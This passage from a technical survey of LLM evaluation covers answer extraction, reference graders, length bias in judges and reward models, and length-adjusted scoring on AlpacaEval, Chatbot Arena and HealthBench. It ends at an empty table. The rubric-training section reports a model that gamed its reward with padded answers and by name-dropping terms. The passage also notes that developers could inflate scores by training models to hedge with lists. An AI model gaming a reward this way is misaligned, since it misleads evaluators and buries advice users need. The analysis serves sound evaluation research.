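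The same three judges served as reference graders on the 100-question samples, and their average score was always within two points of the human grader's. The rule did just as well when a model kept to the format. It agreed with the human grader on all of Gemma's answers to MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, while the judges scored Gemma two points too high on MMLU-Pro.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) seems to contradict these findings. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks, and tests 15 open models on a selection of the questions. For questions with a definite answer, the prompt asked models to put it in a LaTeX box. When the researchers improved answer extraction for the Korean questions and marked all the responses again, the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the old and new orders.

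The new procedure cut the extraction failure rate on Gemma-3-4B's Korean answers from 97.99% to 1.14%. For Olmo-3-7B, the failure rate fell from 66.77% to 14.81%. But 12 of the 15 models already put at least 87% of their answers in a box, so most scores could change only a little. The researchers attribute the small differences in rank mainly to Gemma-3-4B.

BenchHub's researchers also improved how the program found an answer, whereas the largest losses for Gemma-3 27B and Qwen-3 32B in the 36-model study came from matching answers to the correct ones. BenchHub's multiple-choice questions need only a letter, which the program standardises before comparing, and its short answers can have several accepted versions. The rescoring shows that fixing extraction can leave a ranking unchanged when most models already follow the answer format, but not that word overlap or a strict comparison of letters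 is safe.

A rank correlation can also be close to 1 when one model's rank has changed a lot. Spearman's correlation, the usual measure, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and d is the change in each model's rank. If one of 15 models falls two places and the two models that pass it each rise by one, the correlation is 0.989. If one of 36 models falls 18 places and 18 others each rise by one, it is still 0.956. Someone choosing between models would care about that fall, so an evaluator should publish each model's change in rank alongside the correlation.

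After the repair, the researchers checked 160 of the remaining failures by hand. Only two contained a valid answer that the program had missed. The rest gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or gave no answer, so marking them wrong was correct.

### Which answers confuse a reference grader?

Replacing an extraction rule with a language model helps only if the model is good enough. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the rule matched the labels on 88.1% of answers. Qwen-3 14B, prompted only for a verdict, matched them on 98.6%, but Qwen-3 0.6B matched them on 50.2%. Letting graders reason before giving a verdict did not make them more accurate, and accuracy improved little above about 10 billion parameters.

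*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a revised set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which tests whether models know obscure facts without looking them up. The grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. To find answers that even a capable grader marks inconsistently, Haas and colleagues graded each answer ten times at T = 2, a temperature high enough to change the marks on borderline answers, and read the ones whose marks varied most. This method shows which answers are hard to grade, but not how common they are.

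**Added information** was one source of disagreement. One question was who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949, and the reference answer was Sri Prakasa. One model named him but added that his term ran until 27 May 1950, which implicitly corrected the question. The name was right, so the dispute was over whether the added information should count. Under the revised instructions, the grader should mark only the part that answers the question and ignore anything else that doesn't contradict the reference.

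This rule keeps correct answers from being marked wrong for being wordy, but the score doesn't measure the accuracy of the extra sentences. That is acceptable when testing whether the model knows one fact, but a test of the whole text's accuracy would have to check every claim.

**Approximate numbers** were another cause of wrong marks. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure in the reference. One model put the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 at 2,111,532, and the grader marked it wrong because the reference was 2,111,578, a difference of 46.

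Haas and colleagues replaced this instruction with an acceptable range for each question. Of the 201 numerical references they classified, 44% still require an exact match, mostly small counts and fixed values. Another 42% allow about 1% either way, 6% allow about 5%, and the remaining 8% are codes or errors with no meaningful range. With these ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. Gemini led GPT-5 by 3.3 points in the final results, so a change in how the grader treats numbers could affect the ranking of two models with slightly closer scores.

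**Hedging and refusals** caused disagreement over whether the model had attempted the question. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show gives no exact number but makes clear it was a long time. The reference answer was 7. The reply can look like a false claim about the show or a polite way of not answering. The revised instructions include more examples of such replies and class them as not attempted.

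That choice affects the ranking because the benchmark's main score penalises wrong answers more than missing ones. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. If C answers are correct, A are attempted and N is the number of questions, it simplifies to:

score = 2C / (N + A)

Moving an answer from incorrect to not attempted lowers the share of questions attempted (A), which raises the score. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of all questions right, which gave it a score of 28.3% and seventh place. It would have come ninth if models were ranked by the share of all questions they answered correctly. GPT-5 leads o3 by 52.3% to 51.9% on the score, but o3 leads by 51.6% to 50.9% on the share answered correctly. A grader that can't distinguish refusals from wrong answers would therefore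 put cautious models at an unfair disadvantage.

### What if an answer names several candidates?

A long answer can contain more than one guess. The answer "it was Smith, Jones or Brown" includes the right name if the reference is Jones, but the user can't tell from it which name is right. A rule that searches the text for the reference would still mark it correct.

Under Haas and colleagues' instructions, the grader marks the candidate the model commits to, even if the model sounded unsure or mentioned others first. If the right answer is Jones, "Probably Jones, though some sources say Smith" would be correct. If the model never commits to one candidate, the answer counts as not attempted. The instructions treat a list of claims differently. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because it states as fact that Susan is one of them.

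Suppose model A answers 100 questions. It gives a single right answer to 40 and a single wrong answer to 30. For the other 30, it lists three candidates, one of which is right. Model B always gives one answer and gets 55 right, so it scores 55% on the measure above.

| Treatment of A's 30 lists | Correct | Attempted | A's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 70 | 100 | 70.0% | A |
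| Count them as not attempted | 40 | 70 | 47.1% | B |
| Count them as incorrect | 40 | 100 | 40.0% | B |
| Make A choose; one in three choices is right | 50 | 100 | 50.0% | B |

Counting the lists as correct rewards A for not choosing an answer, and a developer could raise the score further by training the model to list more names. Making the model choose is the best way to measure its knowledge, but the evaluator has to request this before the test. If the answers have already been collected, "not attempted" is the fairest label. It still leaves A slightly better off than a model that guesses wrong on all 30, which is reasonable because A's answers did not mislead anyone.

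The commitment rule also works for an answer that includes its reasoning. If a model first gets 41 for the pencil question and then corrects it to 39, the grader should mark the 39. Artificial Analysis' extraction rule takes the last match for the same reason.

### Do graders make more mistakes on longer answers?

A long answer gives a grader more text to search and more intermediate results that it could mistake for the final one. This happened in the 36-model study, where 80 of the 3,212 answers that people checked led to disagreements. Wordy answers accounted for 22% of those disagreements, or about 0.5% of all the answers checked. That share is small, but those answers were at most 2,048 tokens long.

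In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer texts. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets of research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and worked solutions, with an average length of about 9,250 tokens. They split each dataset into four equal groups by length and measured how often four judge models agreed with the expert verdicts in each group.

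The relationship between length and accuracy varied between sets of texts. Accuracy generally fell as length increased on one set of research reports, the surveys and the worked solutions. On the other set of research reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. Some judges were more accurate on longer creative writing, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

Only the worked solutions, from a dataset called VerifyBench, have a right answer to check against. Judges were less accurate on the longer solutions, but they did not see the correct answer, so they had to work out for themselves whether each solution was right. The longer solutions also probably belong to harder problems, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Each length group contained only 79 solutions, which gives each judge's accuracy a margin of error of about 11 points.

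In a separate comparison, giving the judges the correct answer raised their accuracy on the worked solutions from 54.9% to 81.7%, averaged over eight judge set-ups. The best result was 89.2%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even with the correct answer, the judges were wrong far more often than the Nemotron labels in the 36-model study. The length of the solutions, about 3,050 tokens on average, is one possible reason, but the two studies also used different questions and graders. A better test would add irrelevant text to the same solutions and give the grader the correct answer each time.

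A very long answer can also go unmarked because the prompt exceeds the judge's input limit. This happened with some prompts in LongJudgeBench, especially those that included a reference and a rubric as well as the text. Chen and colleagues counted these cases as mistakes by the judge. In an ordinary evaluation, the model that wrote the answer could get a zero instead, so evaluators should record these failures separately.

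When a question has no single correct answer, a judge may also prefer a longer response because of its length. This preference has less influence when the correct answer is known, because the grader only has to decide whether the response matches it.

### Should a wrong format count as a wrong answer?

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* defends marking unextractable answers wrong because they partly reflect a model's ability to follow instructions in the language of the test. Gemma-3-4B failed to box its answer far more often in Korean than in English, where extraction failed 13.33% of the time. The prompts made the same request in both languages, so the difference is evidence about the model's Korean. The format can also matter in practice, since a program that expects a single letter can't use a correct answer in another form.

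*EuroLLM-22B* takes the opposite view, arguing that a separate test should measure formatting and that small differences such as bold type should not affect scores for knowledge or mathematics. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but they also want to keep it out of those scores.

The evidence favours separate scores. After improving its answer extraction, BenchHub found an answer in almost all of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses. A score close to zero would have led readers to think the model couldn't answer the questions, when it had mostly failed to put its answers in a box.

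Extraction failures are also a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions. *EuroLLM-22B* reports results on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as avoiding a certain word. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.8%, Qwen-3-32B 81.9% and Gemma-3-27B 80.7%. Gemma scored lowest, yet the extraction rule lowered its score on the GSM8K sample by only 11 points, compared with 31 for Qwen and 35 for Llama. The rule mostly measured whether a model's usual answer format happened to match one pattern.

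A strict format can also make the answers themselves worse. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt, with the Nemotron labels as the mark in each case, so that extraction played no part:

| Prompt | GSM8K | MMLU | CoQA (questions about a passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only "Final answer: X" | 43.1% | 59.4% | 71.3% |
| Reason freely, then end with "Final answer: X" | 73.6% | 62.0% | 76.5% |
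| No format request | 73.6% | 60.5% | 86.7% |

Asking for only the answer prevents verbosity but also stops the model from working the problem out, which lowered its GSM8K score by 30.5 points. Letting the model reason first and then write a short final line avoided that loss. On CoQA, however, scores were 10 points lower even with this request, perhaps because it required an exact quotation from the passage and some correct answers don't appear there word for word. The grading may also have favored longer, unrestricted answers, which have more chances to include the right phrase.

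Combining accuracy and format in one score can reverse a ranking without anyone noticing. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly but follows the format only 80% of the time, while model B answers 75% correctly and always follows it. If A's format errors are unrelated to whether its answers are right, a rule that marks misformatted answers wrong gives A 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and B 75%. B is better for a program that accepts only that format, but A is better for a person who reads the answers. Reporting the two percentages separately would let both users choose the right model.

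## Do judges prefer longer answers for their length?

Some preference judges favour answers for being long, while others are close to neutral and a few automatic graders penalise length. The effect is hard to measure because longer answers often say more. If a judge picks a 300-word explanation over a 100-word one, the extra words may have added useful detail, or the judge may have rewarded the length itself, which is length bias.

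### Why wins for longer answers don't prove a bias

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative requests, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same request in both orders, and a pair counted as a draw unless the two verdicts agreed.

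Saito and colleagues warn that this result doesn't establish a bias, because Vicuna's longer answers may have been better. Suppose one judge counts words and another counts useful details. If longer answers contain more useful details, both judges will choose them equally often, and more comparisons of the same kind won't show which judge is counting words.

Statistical controls can't fully separate a preference for length from a preference for better content. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluations, compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in one dataset and 3.00 places in six-turn conversations from another. With these controls, the result can't be explained by some models writing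 longer and better answers than others, but a model's unusually long answer may also be unusually complete. The same objection applies to *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which found that winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer and attributed this to verbosity bias. Borisov and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting instead that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information.

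Human choices offer a possible standard. In their second experiment, Saito and colleagues used conversations from a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had picked the longer conversation, but agreed less often with those who had picked the shorter one. The researchers measured the bias by subtracting one error rate from the other:

bias = error rate when people preferred the shorter text − error rate when people preferred the longer text

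The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) makes the same comparison using accuracy instead of errors.

This measure can be positive even for a perfect judge, because people make mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and people identify the better answer 80% of the time. They pick the longer answer in 62 pairs, 6 of them wrongly, and the shorter one in 38 pairs, 14 of them wrongly. A perfect judge would disagree with 9.7% of their choices for the longer answer and 36.8% of their choices for the shorter one, which gives a measured bias of 0.27. Much of GPT-4's 0.328 could therefore come from human error. GPT-3.5's higher value is harder to explain this way, since a weaker judge's random errors would pull the measure towards zero.

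### Designs that separate length from content

The most direct test is to pad an answer without adding information. Saito and colleagues describe an early version that repeated items in a list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 did so less than 10%. Repeated items are easy to spot, though, so a judge could pass this test and still favour more natural padding.

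A stronger version varies length and correctness separately. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during training, on solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A language model rewrote solutions at two to three times their length while keeping the final answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one:

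| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

A grader that ignored length would score about the same in both columns. DeBERTa, an older model, did 34 points better when the correct solution was verbose, while the other four did 8 to 25 points worse. Those four seem to penalise length. Part of the gap could come from content, because a longer rewrite can add mistakes to a correct solution or make the error in a wrong one easier to see.

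Evaluators can also cut content from a complete answer and check whether the judge prefers the original. Alongside a padding test, this shows whether a judge that doesn't favour padding can still recognise missing content. It can't detect length bias by itself, because a judge that only counted words would also choose the original.

A third approach uses pairs that people rated as equally good and checks whether the judge tends to prefer the longer answer. The answers are natural, so nobody has to write convincing filler. But answers rated as equal can still differ slightly in quality. If people favour length themselves, the longer answer may be slightly worse in other ways, and the test then measures how much more the judge favours length than people do.

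### A paired test of five judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges on both padded and shortened answers. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so the judges are older than today's leading models. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version of each, averaging 178 words. The expansions were supposed to elaborate without adding facts, so Soumik treated a tie as the right verdict. For the cutting test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, ending each at a complete sentence.

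The expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and ties count as zero. Soumik tried several prompts: a basic one, one that asked the judge to reason step by step, and a combined one that also asked for scores on five criteria. Soumik ran the combined prompt with the answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the complete answer to the cut one under the basic prompt.

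| Judge | Expansion: basic | Expansion: step by step | Expansion: combined | Chose complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Under the basic prompt, Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, while Claude chose the shorter answer in 6 more pairs. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 14 pairs either way. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favoured longer answers, but Claude may have been neutral. The difference between Llama and Claude is too large to be due to chance, so a length bias measured in one judge shouldn't be assumed in another. The four reward models are better evidence than Claude that a judge can prefer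 shorter answers.

All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time under every prompt in the table. This shows that the near-neutral expansion scores of Claude and GPT-4o did not come from failing to notice content. It is weaker evidence that Llama and the Gemini models notice content, because a preference for length would have led them to the same choice.

The prompt also affected how much the judges favoured longer answers. GPT-4o went from neutral to favouring longer answers when it had to reason step by step, and Claude moved in the same direction. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on 400 other comparisons from 58.0% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore make a judge agree with people more often while also increasing its preference for longer answers.

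The padding test has two weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the answer counted as longer was the original, which may have had more content. Using only the other 34 pairs would have been a cleaner test. Nobody checked whether people agreed that the padded answers were no better, so the judges may sometimes have rewarded a clearer explanation. The paper also lists as a main claim that every judge preferred concise answers, which contradicts its own results. This claim seems to be left over from an earlier calculation that confused length with position.

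Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges. When the same content appeared both as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type, the scores in favour of formatting ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini Pro. Llama was the exception, at +0.40 for formatting and +0.44 for length. Long answers often have more headings and lists, so some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for formatting.

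### People lean towards longer answers too

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared human and model preferences in *PARIKSHA*. They collected answers from 30 models to questions about health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages. Three people and GPT-4 judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers.

Both the human judges and GPT-4 chose the longer answer more often, and the humans did so slightly more than GPT-4. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suggest that some very long answers may have contained gibberish, because many models handled these languages poorly.

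These are correlations, so they don't show that either the people or GPT-4 was biased. They do show that a model judge can prefer longer answers without preferring them more than people do. Saito and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-4, but they used different conversations and a measure that human error can inflate.

If a ranking is meant to predict which answers users will choose, the judge should share users' preferences, including their preference for longer answers. But that preference can make both human and model votes misleading if the ranking is meant to measure how accurate or useful the answers are.

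### How rubrics reward length without preferring it

Long answers can score higher on a rubric even when the grader ignores length, because more text has more chances to meet the criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and each paragraph has an independent 10% chance of meeting any given criterion. The expected score for n paragraphs is 10 × (1 − 0.9^n), which is 4.1 points for 5 paragraphs and 8.8 for 20. The longer answer earns the extra points legitimately under the rubric, but the score doesn't account for the reader's time unless a criterion penalises unnecessary text.

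Very short answers can lose points for the same reason. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system for medical questions, grouped 525 answers to HealthBench Professional by length. The average rubric score was 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. *MDIA* attributes the low scores to short answers leaving out content that the rubric required. Answer length may also have varied with the kind of question, so the figures don't isolate the effect of shortening an answer.

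Training against a rubric makes the incentive to write long answers much stronger. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on medical requests, using a weighted sum of rubric points as the reward. Its answers became about four times as long. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which the researchers call coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A judge model graded the answers on both sets of criteria.

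The two sets of criteria rank the two models in opposite orders. The trained model leads by 5.5 points on coverage, while the untrained one leads by 28.1 points on the physicians' criteria for an appropriate answer. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the answer not bury the advice to seek care in a mass of text.

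The researchers also edited answers to 300 medical cases to see what the rubric paid for:

- Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.
- Naming only its general topic changed the reward by −0.4 points.
- Deleting the most important recommendation cost 0.9 points, about as much as the reward moved when they merely paraphrased an answer.

A model could therefore leave out the main advice and still score higher by mentioning one more term. Shorter answers did not fix this fault in how the rubric adds up points. When the researchers halved the length limit during training, answers became 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was only 27.1, compared with 26.0 without the change. When they instead grouped the original criteria and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the score rose to 34.9, still well below the untrained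 model's 54.1. Coverage also rose slightly.

### When does a length bias change the ranking?

A judge can have a clear length bias and still rank models in roughly the right order. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that listen to two spoken answers and choose the better one. When people had rated two answers as tied and one was at least five tokens longer, every judge showed a statistically significant preference for the longer answer. Even so, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of models as a judge had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

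Manakul and colleagues give two reasons why the bias largely left the model ranking unchanged. It mainly affected pairs of similar quality, and ties made up only about 20% of the data. It also did not favour particular models, so the extra wins and losses largely cancelled out. The order was not perfectly preserved, though, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation with the human ranking was lower, at 0.81. The human ranking may also reflect a preference for length, which this comparison would not reveal.

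A simple formula shows when the wins and losses stop cancelling out. Suppose the bias affects only close pairs, which an unbiased judge would split evenly between models A and B. Let c be the share of pairs that are close, b the judge's expansion score, and d the share of close pairs in which A's answer is longer minus the share in which B's is longer. The bias then changes A's win rate by:

c × b × d / 2

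In the table, A would win 48% of its comparisons with B under an unbiased judge. The bias scores are for Llama and Claude under Soumik's basic prompt.

| Close pairs | A's answer is longer in | Judge's bias | A's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% of close pairs | +0.44 | 48.0% | B |
| 20% | 90% of close pairs | +0.44 | 51.5% | A |
| 50% | 90% of close pairs | +0.44 | 56.8% | A |
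| 20% | 90% of close pairs | −0.12 | 47.0% | B |

Even a strong bias toward longer answers has no effect on the ranking if each model writes the longer answer half the time. The bias can reverse the order if one model consistently writes longer answers and the gap between the models is small enough. With 20% close pairs and a bias of +0.44, the largest possible change is 4.4 points, so A could not overtake a model that beat it 55% to 45%. The formula would underestimate the effect if length also swayed judges when one answer was clearly better.

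Rankings of the strongest models probably contain more close pairs than Manakul and colleagues' data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested judges on answers from six models of very different ability, then on six answers from a single model. The judges were about 200% more inconsistent on the second set, where the answers were closer in quality. YapBench found that models also differ greatly in how much they write, so a length bias may not affect competitors equally.

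A bias that consistently favours one model doesn't cancel out in the same way. In Watts and colleagues' study, the human and GPT-4 rankings agreed fairly well overall, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.76, which means about 88% of model pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. But GPT-4 ranked its own answers an average of 1.4 places higher than people did, the largest rise among the 11 models compared. A length bias could similarly raise the rank of a model that usually writes more than its rivals.

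Answer length can also affect rankings on rubric benchmarks. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the medical model KMed-31B a score of 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, against 38.59 for GPT-5.6-sol. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. After a length adjustment, GPT-5.6-sol leads by 41.21 to 25.25. The ranking therefore depends on how the benchmark treats length, but these scores don't measure how much of KMed-31B's extra text was useful to the person asking.

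## Can the effect of length be removed from a score?

An evaluator can subtract an estimated effect of length from a score, but the estimate usually mixes a grader's bias with the value of the extra content. Evaluators have tried three methods. Regression uses past verdicts to estimate how much length affects the chance of winning, then predicts the result for answers of equal length. Matching compares only answers of similar length. A fixed penalty deducts points for every character above a set length.

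### Regression: predicting the verdict at equal length

AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model on 805 requests. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and request x, the equation is:

probability that m wins = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

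The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The three parts inside the brackets stand for quality, length and difficulty:

- **Quality:** θ_m − θ_b is the general difference between the two models once the other terms have accounted for length and difficulty.
- **Length:** d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across requests. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so making a very long answer even longer adds little. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length, and each model has its own.
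- **Difficulty:** γ_x is the difficulty of the request, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

After fitting the equation, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all requests. Since tanh(0) = 0, this gives the equation's prediction for two answers of the same length. Suppose the quality term is −0.2, φ is 0.8, and m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Leaving difficulty aside, the bracket comes to −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41, so m wins 60% of the time, compared with 45% when the length term is zero.

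Dubois and colleagues tested the method by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers with answers from the same model when it was told to be brief or wordy:

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be verbose | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Length control cut the range of win rates from 41.4 points to 9.7. After the adjustment, telling the model to be wordy barely raised its win rate, but telling it to be brief still lowered it by 8 points. The win rates can't show whether the regression removed too little of the length effect or the brief answers left out something useful.

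The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the adjusted ranking predicts people's votes better, but weaker evidence that the adjustment removed the length bias, because people also tend to prefer longer answers.

The regression works best when a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If its answers are longer by a similar amount on every request, the length term is almost constant, and the regression can't separate it from the quality term. This can make length hardest to adjust for in the models that most need the adjustment.

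### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. In August 2024 its operators added style control, which extends the usual rating formula with four style terms:

probability that A wins = logistic[(β_A − β_B) + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄]

Here β is a model's rating, and the four s terms are the differences between the answers in length, headings, lists and bold type. The length difference is taken relative to the total length, as (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), where L is the number of tokens. Answers of 600 and 300 tokens give one third, as do answers of 60 and 30. The fit rescales each difference by its standard deviation and estimates the weights w together with the ratings. The models are then ranked by β alone.

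In the original fit, the weight for length was about 0.25, while the other three were each about 0.03 or less. For two models with equal ratings and similar formatting, a weight of 0.25 means an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the site made the style-controlled ranking its default.

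AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas style control uses the same weights for all models. Sharing the weights makes the estimate more stable because every vote contributes to it. But a model that pads its answers gets the same correction as one that adds the same length in useful detail.

### Matching: comparing answers of similar length

AdapAlpaca, which Zhengyu Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the baseline instead of the score. It has reference answers in several length bands and compares each tested answer with a reference from the same band. A padded answer is therefore compared with a longer reference, which had as much room for useful content.

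Matching answers with references of similar length doesn't require an equation for the effect of length, but it means that a model that writes 150 words is compared with short references and one that writes 700 words with long ones. Their win rates are comparable only if the references are equally good for their length. A short reference that leaves out an important point, for example, would be easier to beat.

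An evaluator can avoid this by comparing two models directly, using only questions they answer at about the same length. Suppose A beats B on 57 of 100 questions, but their answers are similar in length on only 30, and A wins 12 of those. A's win rate falls from 57% to 40%. But with 30 questions, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the matched result doesn't show that B is better. The 30 questions may also not represent the full set. If they are mostly simple requests that both models answer in a sentence, the comparison leaves out the tasks where detail matters.

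### A fixed charge per character

OpenAI uses a simpler method for HealthBench Professional, its 2026 benchmark of 525 requests from clinicians. If s is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1 and length is the number of characters in the final answer, then:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

For this benchmark, c is 0.0000294, or 2.94 percentage points per 1,000 characters. The score of a 2,000-character answer is unchanged, while a 3,000-character answer loses 2.94 points and a 1,000-character answer gains 2.94. Reasoning tokens don't count toward length.

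To estimate c, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measured how their scores changed with length, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains. The same document gives separate rates for three other versions of HealthBench:

| Benchmark | Points deducted per extra 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.40 |
| HealthBench Professional | 2.94 |
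| HealthBench | 5.98 |
| HealthBench Hard | 7.84 |

The low rate for HealthBench Consensus is expected, since OpenAI's models already score about 95% on it and longer answers can add little to the score. HealthBench Hard is a subset of HealthBench, but its rate is 31% higher, so the effect of length varies between questions even within one benchmark.

The choice of 2,000 characters does not affect the ranking, because replacing it with 3,000 would add the same number of points to every model's score. Only c and the difference in average length between models can change the order.

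### How the charge moves KMed-31B

This length adjustment puts the medical model KMed-31B behind GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters, 2,100 above the reference length, so it loses 0.0000784 × 2,100 = 0.165, or about 16.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers average about 1,700 characters, about 300 below the reference length, so it gains about 2.4 points. The table gives the exact scores that KMed-31B's developers report for models answering without a reasoning stage. The average lengths are calculated from the difference between each model's scores with and without the adjustment.

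| Model | Raw score | Average length | Change | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 4,100 | −16.62 | 25.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 1,700 | +2.62 | 41.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 2,800 | −6.32 | 31.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 2,600 | −4.45 | 18.50 |

KMed-31B falls from first place to third. A lower charge could have left it first, so it is worth calculating the rate at which two models would tie:

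break-even rate = (raw score of A − raw score of B) / (length of A − length of B)

KMed-31B leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.28 points but writes about 2,450 more characters, so subtracting about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters would erase its lead. OpenAI estimates the effect of length at 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. Even if that estimate were five times too high, GPT-5.6 Sol would score higher after the adjustment.

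Another reversal in the same tests is much less robust. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.94 to 62.36 before the length adjustment and trails it by 57.76 to 59.08 afterwards. The formula deducts 2.94 points per 1,000 characters, and the two models would tie at a deduction of about 2.4. If the true effect of length on these models' scores were 20% smaller than the formula assumes, Claude would keep its lead.

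The rate may be off by more than 20% here, for two reasons. OpenAI estimated it from its own models, and Claude may gain more or less from extra text than those models do. KMed-31B's developers also used GPT-5-mini as the judge, while OpenAI's original report on HealthBench Professional used GPT-5.4, and a different judge may give different credit for the same extra text.

### Raw and adjusted scores for OpenAI's models

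OpenAI publishes the raw score, adjusted score and average length together, which shows what the adjustment does. The next table combines HealthBench results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and, for the newest model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The four models in both documents have the same scores in each.

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score | Rank: raw → adjusted |
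|---|---|---|---|---|
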